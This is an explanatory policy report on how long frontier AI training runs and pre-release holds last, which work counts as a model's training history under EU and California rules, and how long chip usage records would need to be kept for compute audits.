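# How long frontier AI training runs last, how long models wait before release, and what this means for keeping compute records

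## The stages of training a model and the records that chips can keep

Frontier AI models, the most capable of their time, take months to make. A developer trains such a model on thousands of specialised chips, refines it, tests it, and then usually waits days or months before releasing it to customers. The chips and the software that runs them can produce usage records, which show what a chip or a cluster of chips did and when, and which an auditor can check later. A retention period is how long the holder of a usage record must keep it. If the period is too short, records of the early part of a model's training history will be gone before anyone asks to see them. The training history is all the training that produced the model's weights, from the first run to the last update. Weights are the billions of numbers that training adjusts and that determine how the model behaves.

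### From trial runs to later updates

Commercial developers publish little about how they divide up this work. But *K2-Horizon* (2026) documents every stage of training for six open models built by a team at Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence. The largest, with 375 billion parameters, is not among the world's strongest models, but it went through the stages in the usual order.

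Developers first settle the main choices on small trial models, because a full-size run costs too much to repeat. The K2-Horizon team trained small networks of three widths and tried nine learning rates (the size of the adjustment at each step) for every combination of width and batch size (the amount of data processed per step). The results led the team to halve the large model's batch size. Each trial needs few chips, but a developer may run a great many trials. The trial models' weights do not end up in the released model, so rules would need to specify whether these runs count as part of its training history.

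Pretraining comes next and is the first and usually longest stage of training the model itself, in which the model learns to predict large amounts of text or other data. Pretraining the largest K2-Horizon model took 450,000 steps over 15.1 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) and used most of the computation. This stage also uses the most chips at once, because they all have to work on the same model together. In *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, a proposal for monitoring large training runs, Shavit (2023) put the scale at hundreds or thousands of chips for weeks or months. Pretraining produces the base model, from which a developer can make one or more released models.

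Chips fail and training sometimes goes wrong, so the software regularly saves a checkpoint, a copy of the model's weights at one moment of training. The K2-Horizon team saved one about every 250 steps. During pretraining, it returned to a checkpoint older than the latest one 40 times and trained again from there. The longest of these returns undid 4,217 steps. Failures and repeated training add to the run's wall-clock time, the calendar time from start to end including interruptions.

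Developers do not keep all these copies. One set of the large model's final weights takes up 758 gigabytes, and the run would have produced about 1,800 sets at one checkpoint per 250 steps. To save space, the team deleted older checkpoints over time and usually kept one in every 5,000 steps, or about 90 in total, even though it had set out to publish its whole development history.

Post-training is all later training of the same weights. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes its two main methods. In supervised fine-tuning, the model trains on a specific dataset. In reinforcement learning, it receives positive feedback for desirable outputs and negative feedback for undesirable ones. Many developers also add a stage called mid-training, which continues the prediction task on more carefully chosen data. *Midtraining Bridges Pretraining and Posttraining Distributions* (2025)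 points out that the term has no standard definition, so developers may differ on whether they count those days of training as pretraining.

For post-training in *K2-Horizon*, the team used reinforcement learning to make five specialist versions of the large model, each for a field such as search or scientific reasoning. They merged these into one model in a few minutes and then fine-tuned it. A complete history would therefore need records from several runs, some of them simultaneous. Post-training took 13.3 days according to the team's run logs, excluding the gaps between stages in which staff prepared data, ran comparisons or waited for chips. The pretraining records keep getting older during those gaps, even if no chips are working on the model.

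Developers test the model throughout. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* explains that they typically alternate between post-training and tests until the model meets their specifications. Tests and the steps that follow need some chips to run the model, but mostly they need people and calendar time. In internal deployment, the developer's own staff or systems use the model before, or instead of, release. Selected partners may then get access. General release is the date when the public or any paying customer can first use the model; access for partners does not count. The hold before release is the time between the end of training and general release. Running a model for users can use many chips, but it does not change the weights.

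A model's training history can continue after release. A developer can train the released weights further and publish an update, or return to the base model months later and make a different product from it. In both cases, the new model's training history includes the original pretraining.

A GPU-hour is one AI chip working for one hour. (GPUs, or graphics processing units, are the most common kind of AI chip.) Dividing a run's total GPU-hours by the number of chips gives its approximate length. *EngGPT2* (2026), the technical report on a much smaller language model, says that its mid-training used 64 GPUs for an estimated 12,000 GPU-hours and took approximately 7 days. Dividing the GPU-hours by the number of GPUs gives 187.5 hours, or about 7.8 days. Rounding can easily produce a discrepancy of that size, so such estimates are not exact.

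### What a usage record could contain

A minimal record would hold the chip's identity, when a piece of work started and ended, and how much computation it used, normally measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), the basic calculations AI chips perform. The identity is the easiest of these to record. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025), a catalogue of possible measures, rates a central registry of chips, owners and locations as highly feasible in under a year.

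A more ambitious record would also link the chip's work to a particular model. Shavit proposes that the chip's firmware, its built-in control software, should briefly halt the chip at random moments and copy the part of the model in its memory to the developer's own storage. The firmware would then compute a hash of the copy, a short string that is always the same for the same weights and that nobody can feasibly reproduce with different ones. The chip would store the hash or send it to a server that the inspector trusts. The moments have to be random because a developer who knew the schedule could swap in fake weights just beforehand. In Shavit's worked example, each chip takes a snapshot about once every ten days.

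An inspector can learn almost nothing from a hash of a model's weights alone. The developer would also have to keep a transcript of the run, with its training data, settings and intermediate checkpoints, so that the inspector could test whether training according to that transcript would have produced the hashed weights. A retention rule would therefore have to cover the very large store of weights and data as well as the tiny store of hashes, because otherwise the inspector would have nothing to compare the hashes to.

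*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) describes a different device, a second processor sealed in a tamper-proof enclosure with the AI chip. It would attach a "receipt" to each intermediate result, recording how much computation went into it and possibly including a hash of the data. An auditor could follow the receipts back to the random initial weights, adding up the computation along the way. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) also considers records from outside the chip, collected by sensors that measure a data centre's power use or by taps on the network between chips.

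Most of this is still at the design stage. Baker and colleagues write that many of these technologies "have yet to be built or stress-tested". Shavit concedes that firmware has no straightforward way to distinguish a training run from, say, a climate simulation on the same chip. Ordinary software logs already exist, and the K2-Horizon team used its own to reconstruct how long each of its six models had trained. Such logs work well when the auditor trusts the developer, but a developer with something to hide could edit them, so the proposals assign record-keeping to hardware or to someone other than the developer.

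### Why someone would want to reconstruct a past run

A regulator may want to know whether a developer's declaration is true. Rules on AI often apply above some amount of training computation, and the developer reports that amount. *Collection of External Scientific Studies on General-Purpose AI Models* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the European Commission, describes two ways to estimate it, one from the hardware and one from the model's parameters, and suggests checking whether the two agree. The hardware estimate depends on how many chips ran and for how long, which usage records would show. Other rules might concern the training data or the share of reinforcement learning, and an auditor can check those only with the more detailed kind of record.

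Treaty inspectors would have a harder job because they would also have to rule out undeclared runs. Petrie and colleagues describe a method called compute accounting. A developer shows what all its chips did, including the idle ones, and shows that the total matches the capacity of its data centres, leaving no capacity for a secret run. The developer cannot show this for a month without records. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals for international AI agreements. Five include reporting of compute use, and three include rerunning declared workloads to see whether the results match.

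How far back an inspector has to look depends on when the inspection happens. Shavit assumes continuous sampling of chips, and the goal in the worked example is to catch a forbidden run within 30 days of its end. An inspector who arrives only when a model goes on sale has to look back over all of pretraining, post-training and the wait before release.

### Proposals and existing law

No law now in force appears to require chip-level usage records of the kind described here. They are proposals.

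The nearest European rule, Annex XI of the EU AI Act, requires providers of general-purpose AI models to document the total computation used in training, the training time and the known or estimated energy consumption. A provider can comply with a few figures per model and no records for individual chips. Article 19 sets a retention period of at least six months, but it applies to the logs that high-risk AI systems, such as those that screen job applicants, generate automatically once they are in use.

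The US debate is about where chips are. *Should We Track AI Chips?* (Tavenner, 2026) reports growing interest among policymakers in location checks as a way to detect smuggling. The main bill on the subject, the Chip Security Act, would have exporters verify locations by inspections, company attestations or signals from the chip, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) noted that the bill was not yet law in mid-November 2026. Congress was then negotiating it as part of the annual defence bill, with a final text due in December. One provision comes closer to usage records. PolicyRisk's summary of the bill, *Chip Security Act*, lists an official assessment of further security methods, including "workload verification", which means checking what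 a chip computes. The assessment would be a study, and any requirement would have to come later.

Cloud companies keep logs for their own purposes, and for very different lengths of time. *Beyond Training* (2026), a survey of controls on AI models in use, gives a default of 30 to 400 days for audit logs on Vertex AI, Google's cloud service for AI, depending on how the customer stores them. These logs record who did what on the service, but the time they are kept is still a useful indication of what administrators regard as normal. A six-month rule would fall well within that range.

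### An invented example

Suppose a developer starts pretraining on 1 January with 10,000 chips and finishes at the end of May. Post-training uses 2,000 chips from June to August. The developer tests the model and deploys it internally in September, gives selected partners access in October, and releases it generally on 1 November. The law in this example lets the developer delete each usage record after six months, and the developer does so. On the day of release, an auditor asks for the training history.

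| Period | Stage | GPU-hours of training | Records left on 1 November |
|---|---|---|---|
| January to April | Pretraining | 28.8 million | None |
| May | Pretraining | 7.4 million | All |
| June to August | Post-training | 4.4 million | All |
| September | Testing, internal deployment | None | All |
| October | Access for selected partners | None | All |

The records from before May are gone, and those that survive account for 11.9 million of 40.7 million GPU-hours, or 29%. If a rule applied to models trained with more than 20 million GPU-hours, the records would not show that this model had exceeded that threshold. The auditor can see that a partly trained model existed on 1 May, but has no independent evidence of where it came from, what data it was trained on, or whether the developer had built it on an older model.

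Other evidence might fill part of the gap. The developer may have kept some early checkpoints, but these are part of the developer's own account, which the usage records were meant to check. Receipts like those Petrie and colleagues propose could help more, because a chip could add the early entries to one signed running total before the details expire. The auditor would then know how much computation went into the model from January to April, but could not use the total to answer a question about the data unless someone had decided in advance to include that information.

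The developer in this example broke no rule and hid nothing. The first records expired at the start of July, a month into post-training and four months before release. An auditor who asked in June would have found every record intact, but the public did not yet have access to the model.

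## Deciding what a complete training history includes

A retention rule has to specify which computing work belongs to a model's training history, because the oldest item determines how far back the records must reach. Some laws already define what counts as training, but they do so to compare total computation with a threshold. A retention period depends on when the work was done, so one small run from two years ago extends the history back two years, while a huge batch of experiments run alongside pretraining does not lengthen it.

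### Three possible definitions

The narrow definition covers only the final pretraining run. An auditor with these records can check whether that run passed a compute threshold, but cannot see what the developer did to the weights afterwards.

The middle definition covers every run that changed the released weights, including pretraining, mid-training and post-training. It includes runs on separate copies that the developer later merged, such as the five specialist versions of the largest K2-Horizon model. If the developer started from an older model's weights, it also includes the runs that produced that model. With this history, an auditor can trace the released weights back to their random starting values.

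The wide definition adds work that shaped the model without changing its weights. This includes failed runs, experiments, generating synthetic data (training data that a model produces) and training teacher models for distillation, in which one model learns to imitate another, usually stronger one. These records come closest to showing whether the developer declared all its computation, but a treaty inspector would still need records of idle chips and chips that serve users.

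| Definition | First recorded event | Last recorded event | Audit question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow | First step of the final pretraining run | Last step of that run | Did one run pass a compute threshold? |
| Middle | First step of the earliest run whose weights the model inherits | Last change to the weights of the version under audit | Where did the weights come from? |
| Wide | Start of the earliest experiment, data generation or teacher training that contributed | Same as for the middle definition | Did the developer declare all its computation? |

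Developers sometimes undo training steps, as the K2-Horizon team did when it returned to older checkpoints. Strictly, the middle definition excludes these steps because they did not contribute to the final weights. But they fall between the first and last steps of the run, so including them does not lengthen the period the history covers, and an auditor who found days of unexplained chip use in the middle of a run would want to see the records. The simplest rule is to keep all records from the start to the end of each run.

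### How the EU and California count computation

The EU AI Act places extra duties on general-purpose models with systemic risk, and presumes that a model poses such risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) set the general rule that, when counting training compute, a provider (the company that puts the model on the market) should "account for all compute that contributed or will contribute to the model's capabilities".

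A complete training history includes all training that changes the weights, including the training behind any existing weights the provider starts from or merges. It also includes generating synthetic data that the public cannot access, even if the provider discards some of that data. For example, if a model generates 100 samples and the provider trains on the best 10, the computation for all 100 counts.

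The guidelines exempt much of what the wide definition covers. A provider need not count the training of teacher models, or of reward models, which score another model's answers during reinforcement learning. Safety tests and publicly accessible synthetic data are also exempt, as is work that improves the model "only through lessons learnt by humans", such as exploratory research. The EU total therefore lies between the totals under the middle and wide definitions, as an invented example shows. Its amounts are in units of 10²⁴ FLOP, so the EU threshold is 10.

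| Work | Amount | Narrow | Middle | EU count | Wide |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | 8.0 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Post-training | 1.5 | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Generating private synthetic data | 2.0 | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Training a teacher model | 12.0 | No | No | No | Yes |
| Experiments and failed runs | 30.0 | No | No | No | Yes |
| **Total counted** | | 8.0 | 9.5 | 11.5 | 53.5 |

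This model exceeds the EU threshold only because of its synthetic data. An auditor with records for only the middle definition would wrongly place it below the threshold. The guidelines also accept estimates accurate to within 30%, so a provider who honestly reported 9.0 would be within that margin.

Usage records could reduce that uncertainty. One method in the guidelines multiplies the number of chips, the time they ran, their peak speed and the average share of that speed they achieved. If the number of chips changes during training, the provider calculates each period separately and adds the results. One small language model took 370,000 GPU-hours to train on Nvidia's H100 chips, or about 6.5 × 10²³ FLOP assuming they averaged 50% of peak speed. Usage records would leave only the achieved share to estimate, because the type of chip determines the peak speed.

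Under the guidelines, a model's lifecycle begins "at the start of the large pre-training run" and includes all the provider's later development of that model, before or after release. Synthetic data for pretraining can be generated before that run starts, so the EU's count can include computation from before the lifecycle begins.

An earlier draft, the AI Office's *Targeted consultation in preparation of the Commission guidelines* (2025), would have decided what to include mainly by date. The AI Office, the part of the Commission that oversees these rules, proposed leaving out research, prototypes and small test runs before the large pretraining run. It also proposed treating some heavily modified models as new ones, even if the original developer made the changes. The final guidelines dropped the second proposal, so a very large reinforcement learning stage remains part of the training history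 of the model it started from.

Providers should estimate their total computation before pretraining starts and notify the Commission within two weeks if the estimate exceeds the threshold. The Commission may therefore know about a model before its first pretraining record exists. A provider that expects to stay below the threshold should still monitor its computation throughout the model's lifecycle, although a running total would be enough. The guidelines are not binding, but the Commission bases its enforcement on them. *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) reports that the Commission's enforcement powers took effect on 2 August 2026, with fines of up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million.

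California's SB 53 has a higher threshold, 10²⁶ operations, and a much shorter rule for counting them. In the copy in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), the total includes "the original training run" and "any subsequent fine-tuning, reinforcement learning, or other material modifications" by the developer. This is close to the middle definition. The rule does not mention synthetic data, experiments or teacher models.

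SB 53's retention period applies to documents, not usage records. A developer that redacts the safety documents it has to publish must keep the unredacted information for five years. The law also requires California's Department of Technology to review the law's definitions every year, starting by 1 January 2027, and to consider whether people outside the company could verify that a model falls under them. Usage records would make this verification easier.

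A rule that doesn't specify which training counts invites disagreement. The Biden administration's Executive Order 14110 on AI, which is no longer in force, set a threshold of 10²⁶ operations. *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (2025) points out that the order did not specify whether fine-tuning counted. Yet *Three issues undermining compute-based AI policies*, written by the research group Epoch AI with Google DeepMind staff, describes the order as adding pretraining and post-training compute together.

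### Why pretraining alone is not enough

There were once good arguments for the narrow definition. Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, noted that the research linking computation to performance had measured pretraining. Fine-tuning used little computation by comparison, and it was impractical to measure because developers and their customers fine-tune the same model many times.

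Epoch AI estimates that pretraining took 90–99% of training computation when the EU drafted the AI Act. Post-training has grown since then. By 2025, computation for reasoning training, which teaches a model to work through problems, was growing about tenfold every three to five months, compared with four to five times a year for pretraining. For R1-Zero, a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, reinforcement learning took a fifth as much computation as pretraining and raised the model's score on a mathematics competition from 10% to 71%. Records kept under the narrow definition would have left out this reinforcement learning.

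The main industry proposal, the *Issue Brief* from the Frontier Model Forum, an association of large AI companies, also goes beyond pretraining. It recommends leaving out discarded versions and branches because the final model does not explicitly include information from them. But if a developer combines separately trained models and then trains the result, the brief counts all of that computation. It would also let developers report only the best variant of each base model in a fixed period, such as six months. An auditor with questions about another variant might then have no declared total to start from and would depend even more on the records.

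### How much computation falls outside the final runs

Most of the computation AI companies use for research and development does not go into the models they release. Denain and Wu (2026) estimated the share in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* for OpenAI and for two Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai, which disclosed their spending when they listed on the Hong Kong stock exchange.

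| Company | R&D compute spending | Period of spending | Share for final training runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | $5 billion | 2024 | 9.6% |
| MiniMax | $141 million | October 2024 to September 2025 | 22.6% |
| Z.ai | $216 million | July 2024 to June 2025 | 12.3% |

For the Chinese companies, Denain and Wu compared spending in each period with the models released over a period one quarter later. They estimated the computation used for each model and converted it to dollars, using ranges for chip prices and for how efficiently the chips worked.

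Their "final training run" includes both pretraining and post-training, so these shares correspond roughly to the middle definition. Records under that definition would leave out between 77% and 90% of the three companies' R&D compute spending. The narrow definition would leave out more. For example, if post-training made up a fifth of the cost of OpenAI's final runs, pretraining would account for only 7.7% of the company's R&D compute spending.

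The estimates are rough. One video model, Hailuo 02, makes up about 40% of MiniMax's estimated spending on final runs, and it could have cost from $5 million to $51 million. Without the Hailuo models, MiniMax's share would be about 12%. OpenAI's figure is for 2024, and the company has since committed to spending about $50 billion on compute in 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer*. OpenAI's share may have changed as its budget grew.

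Denain and Wu also note that they measured spending, not FLOP. Experiments tend to use chips less efficiently, so final runs probably made up a larger share of operations than of spending. But spending may be the better guide for record-keeping because it roughly follows chip time. An hour of chip time needs the same length of record whether the chip runs at half speed or full speed.

Some of the other 77–90% went into basic research or models that the companies never released, so it doesn't belong in the history of a released model, even under the wide definition. Still, the choice of definition can change which of two models appears to have used more computation. GPT-5's final training run used less computation than GPT-4.5's, but GPT-5 likely took more to develop when experiments are included, according to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5*. OpenAI's projected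 R&D compute spending rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to about $9 billion in 2025.

### Distillation and synthetic data

Distillation uses computation to train a teacher model, run it to produce outputs, and train a student model to imitate those outputs. Only the last step changes the student's weights, and it can be a small part of the total computation. Epoch AI gives the example of DistilBERT, an early distilled model that kept 97% of its teacher's capabilities, although training it took only 3% as much computation as training the teacher. More recently, Meta distilled smaller Llama 4 models from a larger one, Behemoth.

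Generating synthetic data can also take a lot of computation. It accounted for about 25% of the pretraining compute budget for Microsoft's phi-4, which Epoch AI describes as a relatively extreme case. The data came from OpenAI's GPT-4o.

An auditor tracing the source of a student model's abilities needs the teacher's records, or at least a reliable statement of which teacher the developer used. To trace only the student's weights, the auditor doesn't need those records unless the developer copied some of the teacher's weights into the student at the start. The EU already requests similar information in the training data summaries required by the AI Act, which *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models* (2026) sets out a way to score. The form for these summaries includes questions about which models on the market generated synthetic data, and about models not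 on the market, including the provider's own. A statement naming the teacher would outlast the teacher's usage records, but without those records an auditor would have to take it on trust.

### Whether to keep records of everything

The narrow and middle definitions rely on developers to label their runs honestly. A developer could call a run a failed experiment, wait for the records to expire and then build a product on its weights. It could also use most of the computation to train a large teacher model that it never releases, and declare only the small student. Even an honest developer may not know at the time which experiment will become a product. Under the wide definition, the records would survive in all these cases.

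On Denain and Wu's figures, records of all R&D computation would cover roughly four to ten times as much chip time as records of the final runs alone. That is probably affordable if each entry is short, giving only a chip's identity, the time and the amount of work. It would cost much more if developers also had to keep the checkpoints and data from every experiment for an auditor to test. Records of experiments could also reveal a company's research plans, which would give developers more reason to resist.

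A harder problem is that the wide definition has no natural starting point. A teacher model may itself have been trained by an earlier teacher, and findings from an experiment three years ago may still influence today's models. A rule would have to set a cutoff, for example by including a model's teacher but not the teacher's own teacher.

Another company would also hold some of the records. Denain and Wu cite Anthropic's disclosure that MiniMax had extracted over 13 million exchanges from Anthropic's model Claude for distillation. MiniMax would not have the usage records from Claude's training, so a retention rule for MiniMax could not make them available. The AI Office recognised a milder version of this problem in its draft, which let providers use reasonable estimates for synthetic data from other companies' models.

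### The middle definition as the working choice

The middle definition is the best basis for calculating a retention period. It starts and ends with changes to the weights, which an auditor could check against the kind of hashes Shavit proposed. It closely matches California's rule and covers the part of the EU count that every provider must include. Developers also publish more about training and release dates than about their experiments, so public evidence can support an estimate.

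A developer should keep the records of any training run, even one it considers a failure, for as long as it keeps the resulting weights. Those weights could still end up in a product, and the product's training history would be incomplete without the records.

The narrow definition would hardly shorten the retention period, because the training history normally starts with the same step under either definition. In the earlier invented example, the January records would still have to last ten months, until the auditor's visit. The narrow definition would only reduce the number of records, by leaving out those from post-training.

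The wide definition could lengthen the period considerably. If the developer in that example had begun training a teacher model the previous July, the oldest records would have to last 16 months. A period calculated from the middle definition is therefore a minimum for anyone who wants the wider history. EU auditors who want to check the 10²⁵ threshold would need a smaller extension, back to when the developer first generated private synthetic data for the model.

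## Measuring how long pretraining takes

Under the middle definition, the oldest record an auditor needs usually dates from the first day of pretraining. Most large models with published figures spent one to three months in pretraining. Few developers publish the start and end dates of a run, so outsiders have to estimate its length by dividing the GPU-hours by the number of chips. This estimate is usually too short, sometimes by weeks.

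### From GPU-hours to days

If all the chips work for the whole run, its length is:

days = GPU-hours ÷ (number of chips × 24)

Meta released Llama 3.1 405B, a model with 405 billion parameters, in July 2024. The company's technical report, *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), puts the number of chips at up to 16,384 H100s. The GPU-hours come from Meta's model card, a short summary of the model's properties. Copies of the card in Microsoft's *Meta Llama 3.1 70B* and in NVIDIA's software catalogue both give 30.84 million GPU-hours for the 405B model:

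30,840,000 ÷ (16,384 × 24) = 78 days

DeepSeek-V3, which DeepSeek released in December 2024, needed less than a tenth as many GPU-hours. *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) gives 2.664 million for pretraining on 2,048 H800s, a version of the H100 for the Chinese market:

2,664,000 ÷ (2,048 × 24) = 54 days

This fits DeepSeek's statement that pretraining took "less than two months". The company then used another 119,000 GPU-hours to extend the length of text the model can handle, which would take 2.4 days on the same cluster.

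DeepSeek seems to have calculated its total rather than measured it. The company reports that each trillion tokens took 180,000 GPU-hours, or 3.7 days, and that it trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. Multiplying the GPU-hours by the number of trillions gives exactly the reported total of 2.664 million GPU-hours. If DeepSeek calculated its total this way, the 54 days exclude any time when training was stopped. Its description of the run as taking "less than two months" leaves room for about a week of such stoppages.

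If a developer publishes the speed of training instead of the GPU-hours, there is another way to calculate the length:

days = tokens ÷ (tokens per second × 86,400)

The example cluster in NVIDIA's testing instructions processes 161,280 tokens per second, so it would take about 72 days to get through a trillion tokens.

The same method works with operation counts. Meta used 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP to pretrain the 405B model, and each chip performed about 400 trillion operations per second when 16,384 ran together. At that speed, pretraining takes 26.4 million GPU-hours, or 67 days. The model card's GPU-hour figure is 17% higher. The card defines training time as the total GPU time required to train the model, so the extra hours could include post-training as well as time lost to failures. If post-training accounts for a large part of them, the 78 days implied by the card's figure is slightly too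 long for pretraining alone.

### Chips that join late

Dividing by the largest number of chips a run ever used gives the shortest time in which those chips could have done the work. The real run takes longer if some chips join late.

*Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) reports wall-clock times for a 32-billion-parameter model from the Allen Institute for AI, a US non-profit. Pretraining ran on 512 H100s for 9.5 days and then on 1,024 for another 35 days, including all crashes and restarts. The total was 44.5 days and about 977,000 GPU-hours. Someone who knew only the GPU-hours and the final number of chips would calculate 40 days. Dividing by the average number of chips, 915, gives the right answer, but calculating that average requires knowing the dates.

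The team also counts the two short stages that followed as part of pretraining. Mid-training took 1.5 days and consisted of two simultaneous runs on 512 chips each, which the team then merged. Training on longer texts took about a day. This brought the total to around 47 days.

Llama 3.1 405B may have a larger error of the same kind, because Meta's report lists one stage of pretraining on 8,192 chips and two on 16,384. The same work takes twice as long on half the chips. If Meta did a fifth of the work on 8,192 chips, the run took 94 days instead of 78, and if it did half, the run took 118 days.

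For some models, dividing GPU-hours by the number of chips doesn't give a useful estimate of training time. *ALLaM* (2024), a report on a family of Arabic and English models, gives a total of about 5 million GPU-hours and says that the developers had between 128 and 1,024 chips at different times. Training would have taken 203 days with 1,024 chips and four and a half years with 128. The total also covers several models, some of which the developers may have trained at the same time.

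### Interruptions

Meta published a log of interruptions during 54 days of pretraining the 405B model. Training stopped 466 times, or once every 2.8 hours on average. Meta had planned 47 of these stops, for example to update firmware or change the dataset. The other 419 were unexpected.

| Cause of unexpected interruption | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| GPUs, including their memory | 268 | 64% |
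| Software bugs | 54 | 13% |
| Network switches and cables | 35 | 8% |
| Unplanned maintenance of host computers | 32 | 8% |
| Other causes | 30 | 7% |

(The text of Meta's report puts the GPU share at 58.7%, but the counts in its log add up to 64%.)

A single broken chip can stop the whole job because all the chips have to stay in step, so larger runs stop more often. *TrainMover* (2024), a paper on a system for recovering from interruptions, cites an average of 7.9 hours between failures for jobs on 1,024 chips at Meta, compared with 2.7 hours for Llama 3.

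Even so, more than 90% of the elapsed time went into useful training, so Meta lost at most 5.4 of the 54 days, or an average of 17 minutes per interruption. Software handled nearly all the restarts, and staff had to intervene significantly only three times. Lost time could also explain up to 2.9 million of the 4.4 million extra GPU-hours in the model card. The 78 days therefore probably include most of the time lost to interruptions, but not the delay from starting with fewer chips.

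The Olmo team lost more time to crashes, restarts and periods of slow running. At full speed, each chip processed 1,960 tokens per second, so the 5.5 trillion tokens should have taken about 780,000 GPU-hours, but the run used 977,000, or 25% more. An outsider who knew the full speed and the final number of chips would have calculated 32 days, but the run took 44.5. If records were kept for only 32 days, those from the first 12 days would have been deleted by the end of this stage.

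### What developers count as GPU-hours

Apertus is a fully open model with 70 billion parameters, made by the Swiss universities ETH Zurich and EPFL with the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre. Its technical report, *Apertus* (2025), gives about 6 million GPU-hours for the main run. On 4,096 chips, the most the run used, that would take about 61 days. But *An Engineering Journey Training Large Language Models at Scale on Alps* (Coles, Schuppli and colleagues, 2026) reports that the run took roughly three months.

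Part of the difference arose because some of the training used only 2,048 chips. The rest arose because the developers' count of 6 million GPU-hours leaves out failures, downtime, the loading of weights and the slow early period, which is why the technical report calls it an underestimate. That total is close to what the chips would have needed at their best speed. Coles and colleagues measured about 723 tokens per second per chip after fixing the main problems, and at that speed 15 trillion tokens take 5.8 million GPU-hours.

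Many of the problems arose because the engineers were using a scientific supercomputer for a new purpose. A defect in the operating system often crashed machines during long jobs, and other users' work slowed down the shared storage. For a time, a faulty software library made large jobs almost certain to fail at the start. The technical report estimates that with a working setup, training the model on 4,096 chips would realistically take about 90 days, including overheads. That is 8.8 million GPU-hours, 47% more than the published figure.

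The gap is even wider for the next version. *Apertus 1.5* (2026) lists about 2 million GPU-hours for the logged production runs, while the whole project had an allocation of 9 million. The smaller number leaves out post-training, evaluation, experiments, idle time and some training phases missing from the log. An outsider who divided the 9 million by the number of chips would get a far longer run than the log shows. A published total is therefore hard to interpret unless the developer explains whether it comes from logs, an allocation of computer time or a typical speed.

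### Repeated work and false starts

Rolling back to an earlier checkpoint need not add much time. The K2-Horizon team's longest rollback undid less than 1% of the run's steps, and DeepSeek reports that it never had to roll back while training DeepSeek-V3.

False starts can take more time. *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* (Sirovatka, Jaghouar and colleagues, 2026) describes the training of a 400-billion-parameter model from the US start-up Arcee AI. Trinity Large is a mixture-of-experts model, which uses only some of its parts, called experts, for each token. In the initial runs, the mechanism that chooses the experts was unstable. The team made changes, including to how the model spreads work among the experts, and the final run was smooth.

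Under the middle definition, a false start belongs to the training history only if the final run continued from one of its checkpoints. To check this, an auditor would need the records of the earlier attempt.

Even a successful run may look like many separate jobs in the usage records. On the Swiss supercomputer, each job had a time limit, so the software saved a checkpoint shortly before the limit and the next job in the queue continued from it. The records need to link these jobs, for example by including a hash of the checkpoint each one started from. Otherwise, an auditor might mistake the latest job for the whole run. The retention period also has to reach back to the first job.

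### Five runs compared

The table shows the main stage of pretraining for five models. It leaves out the short stages that followed for Olmo 3 and DeepSeek-V3.

| Model | Chips | GPU-hours | Computed days | Stated length | Quality of the source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B (2024) | Up to 16,384 H100s | 30.84 million | 78 | At least 54 days | Good: technical report and model card, but the hours may include post-training |
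| DeepSeek-V3 (2024) | 2,048 H800s | 2.664 million | 54 | Less than two months | Good: technical report, but the hours probably come from a typical speed |
| Olmo 3 32B (2025) | 512, then 1,024 H100s | 0.98 million, from the stated days | 40 | 44.5 days | Very good: wall-clock time in the technical report |
| Apertus 70B (2025) | 2,048 to 4,096 GH200s | About 6 million | 61 | About three months | Good: two reports by the developers, but the hours leave out downtime |
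| Trinity Large (2026) | 2,048 B300s | 1.6 million, from the stated days | None | 33 days | Fair: chips from the technical report, days from an interview |

Lucas Atkins, Arcee's chief technology officer, told VentureBeat that for Trinity Large, "Pre-training was 33 days". This fits Arcee AI's *Trinity Large*, which reports that the budget paid for "just over 30 days" on the machines. It is unclear whether the 33 days include the unstable first attempts. The run probably took place around the end of 2025, because Arcee AI's *The Trinity Manifesto*, published during training, announced the model for January 2026.

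Newer chips made this run much shorter. Atkins estimated that it would have taken two to three months on the previous generation, which includes the H100. The B300s were so new that faults were common at first. To limit delays, the team kept spare machines ready and set an alarm to go off if no training step finished within three minutes.

Developers partly choose how long pretraining lasts. Arcee had a fixed budget for the machines and made the model's design more efficient to fit the run within it. It had 20 trillion tokens of data ready and used 17 trillion. The Olmo team planned its schedule for 5.93 trillion tokens but stopped at 5.5 trillion. The engineers in Switzerland temporarily moved more machines to the project to meet release deadlines. A developer that is running late can add chips or train on less data, which may be one reason models of such different sizes all took between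 one and about three months.

Developers with few chips or a shared computer may take much longer. *Salamandra Technical Report* (2025), which covers a family of models from the Barcelona Supercomputing Center, gives 36 days of effective pretraining for the model with 2 billion parameters and 49 days for the one with 7 billion. It estimates about 215 days for the 40-billion-parameter model, which was still training at the time. The real times were longer because hardware failed and because jobs had to wait in a queue after the cluster opened to other users. With a retention period of six months, the developers could have deleted the first records of the 40-billion-parameter run before it ended. This model is far from the frontier, but it shows that a small model can take a long time to train.

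Older model cards sometimes give training dates but little else. *Llama 2* (2023) reports that Meta trained the Llama 2 family between January and July 2023. That period covers several models, so it is probably longer than any single pretraining run.

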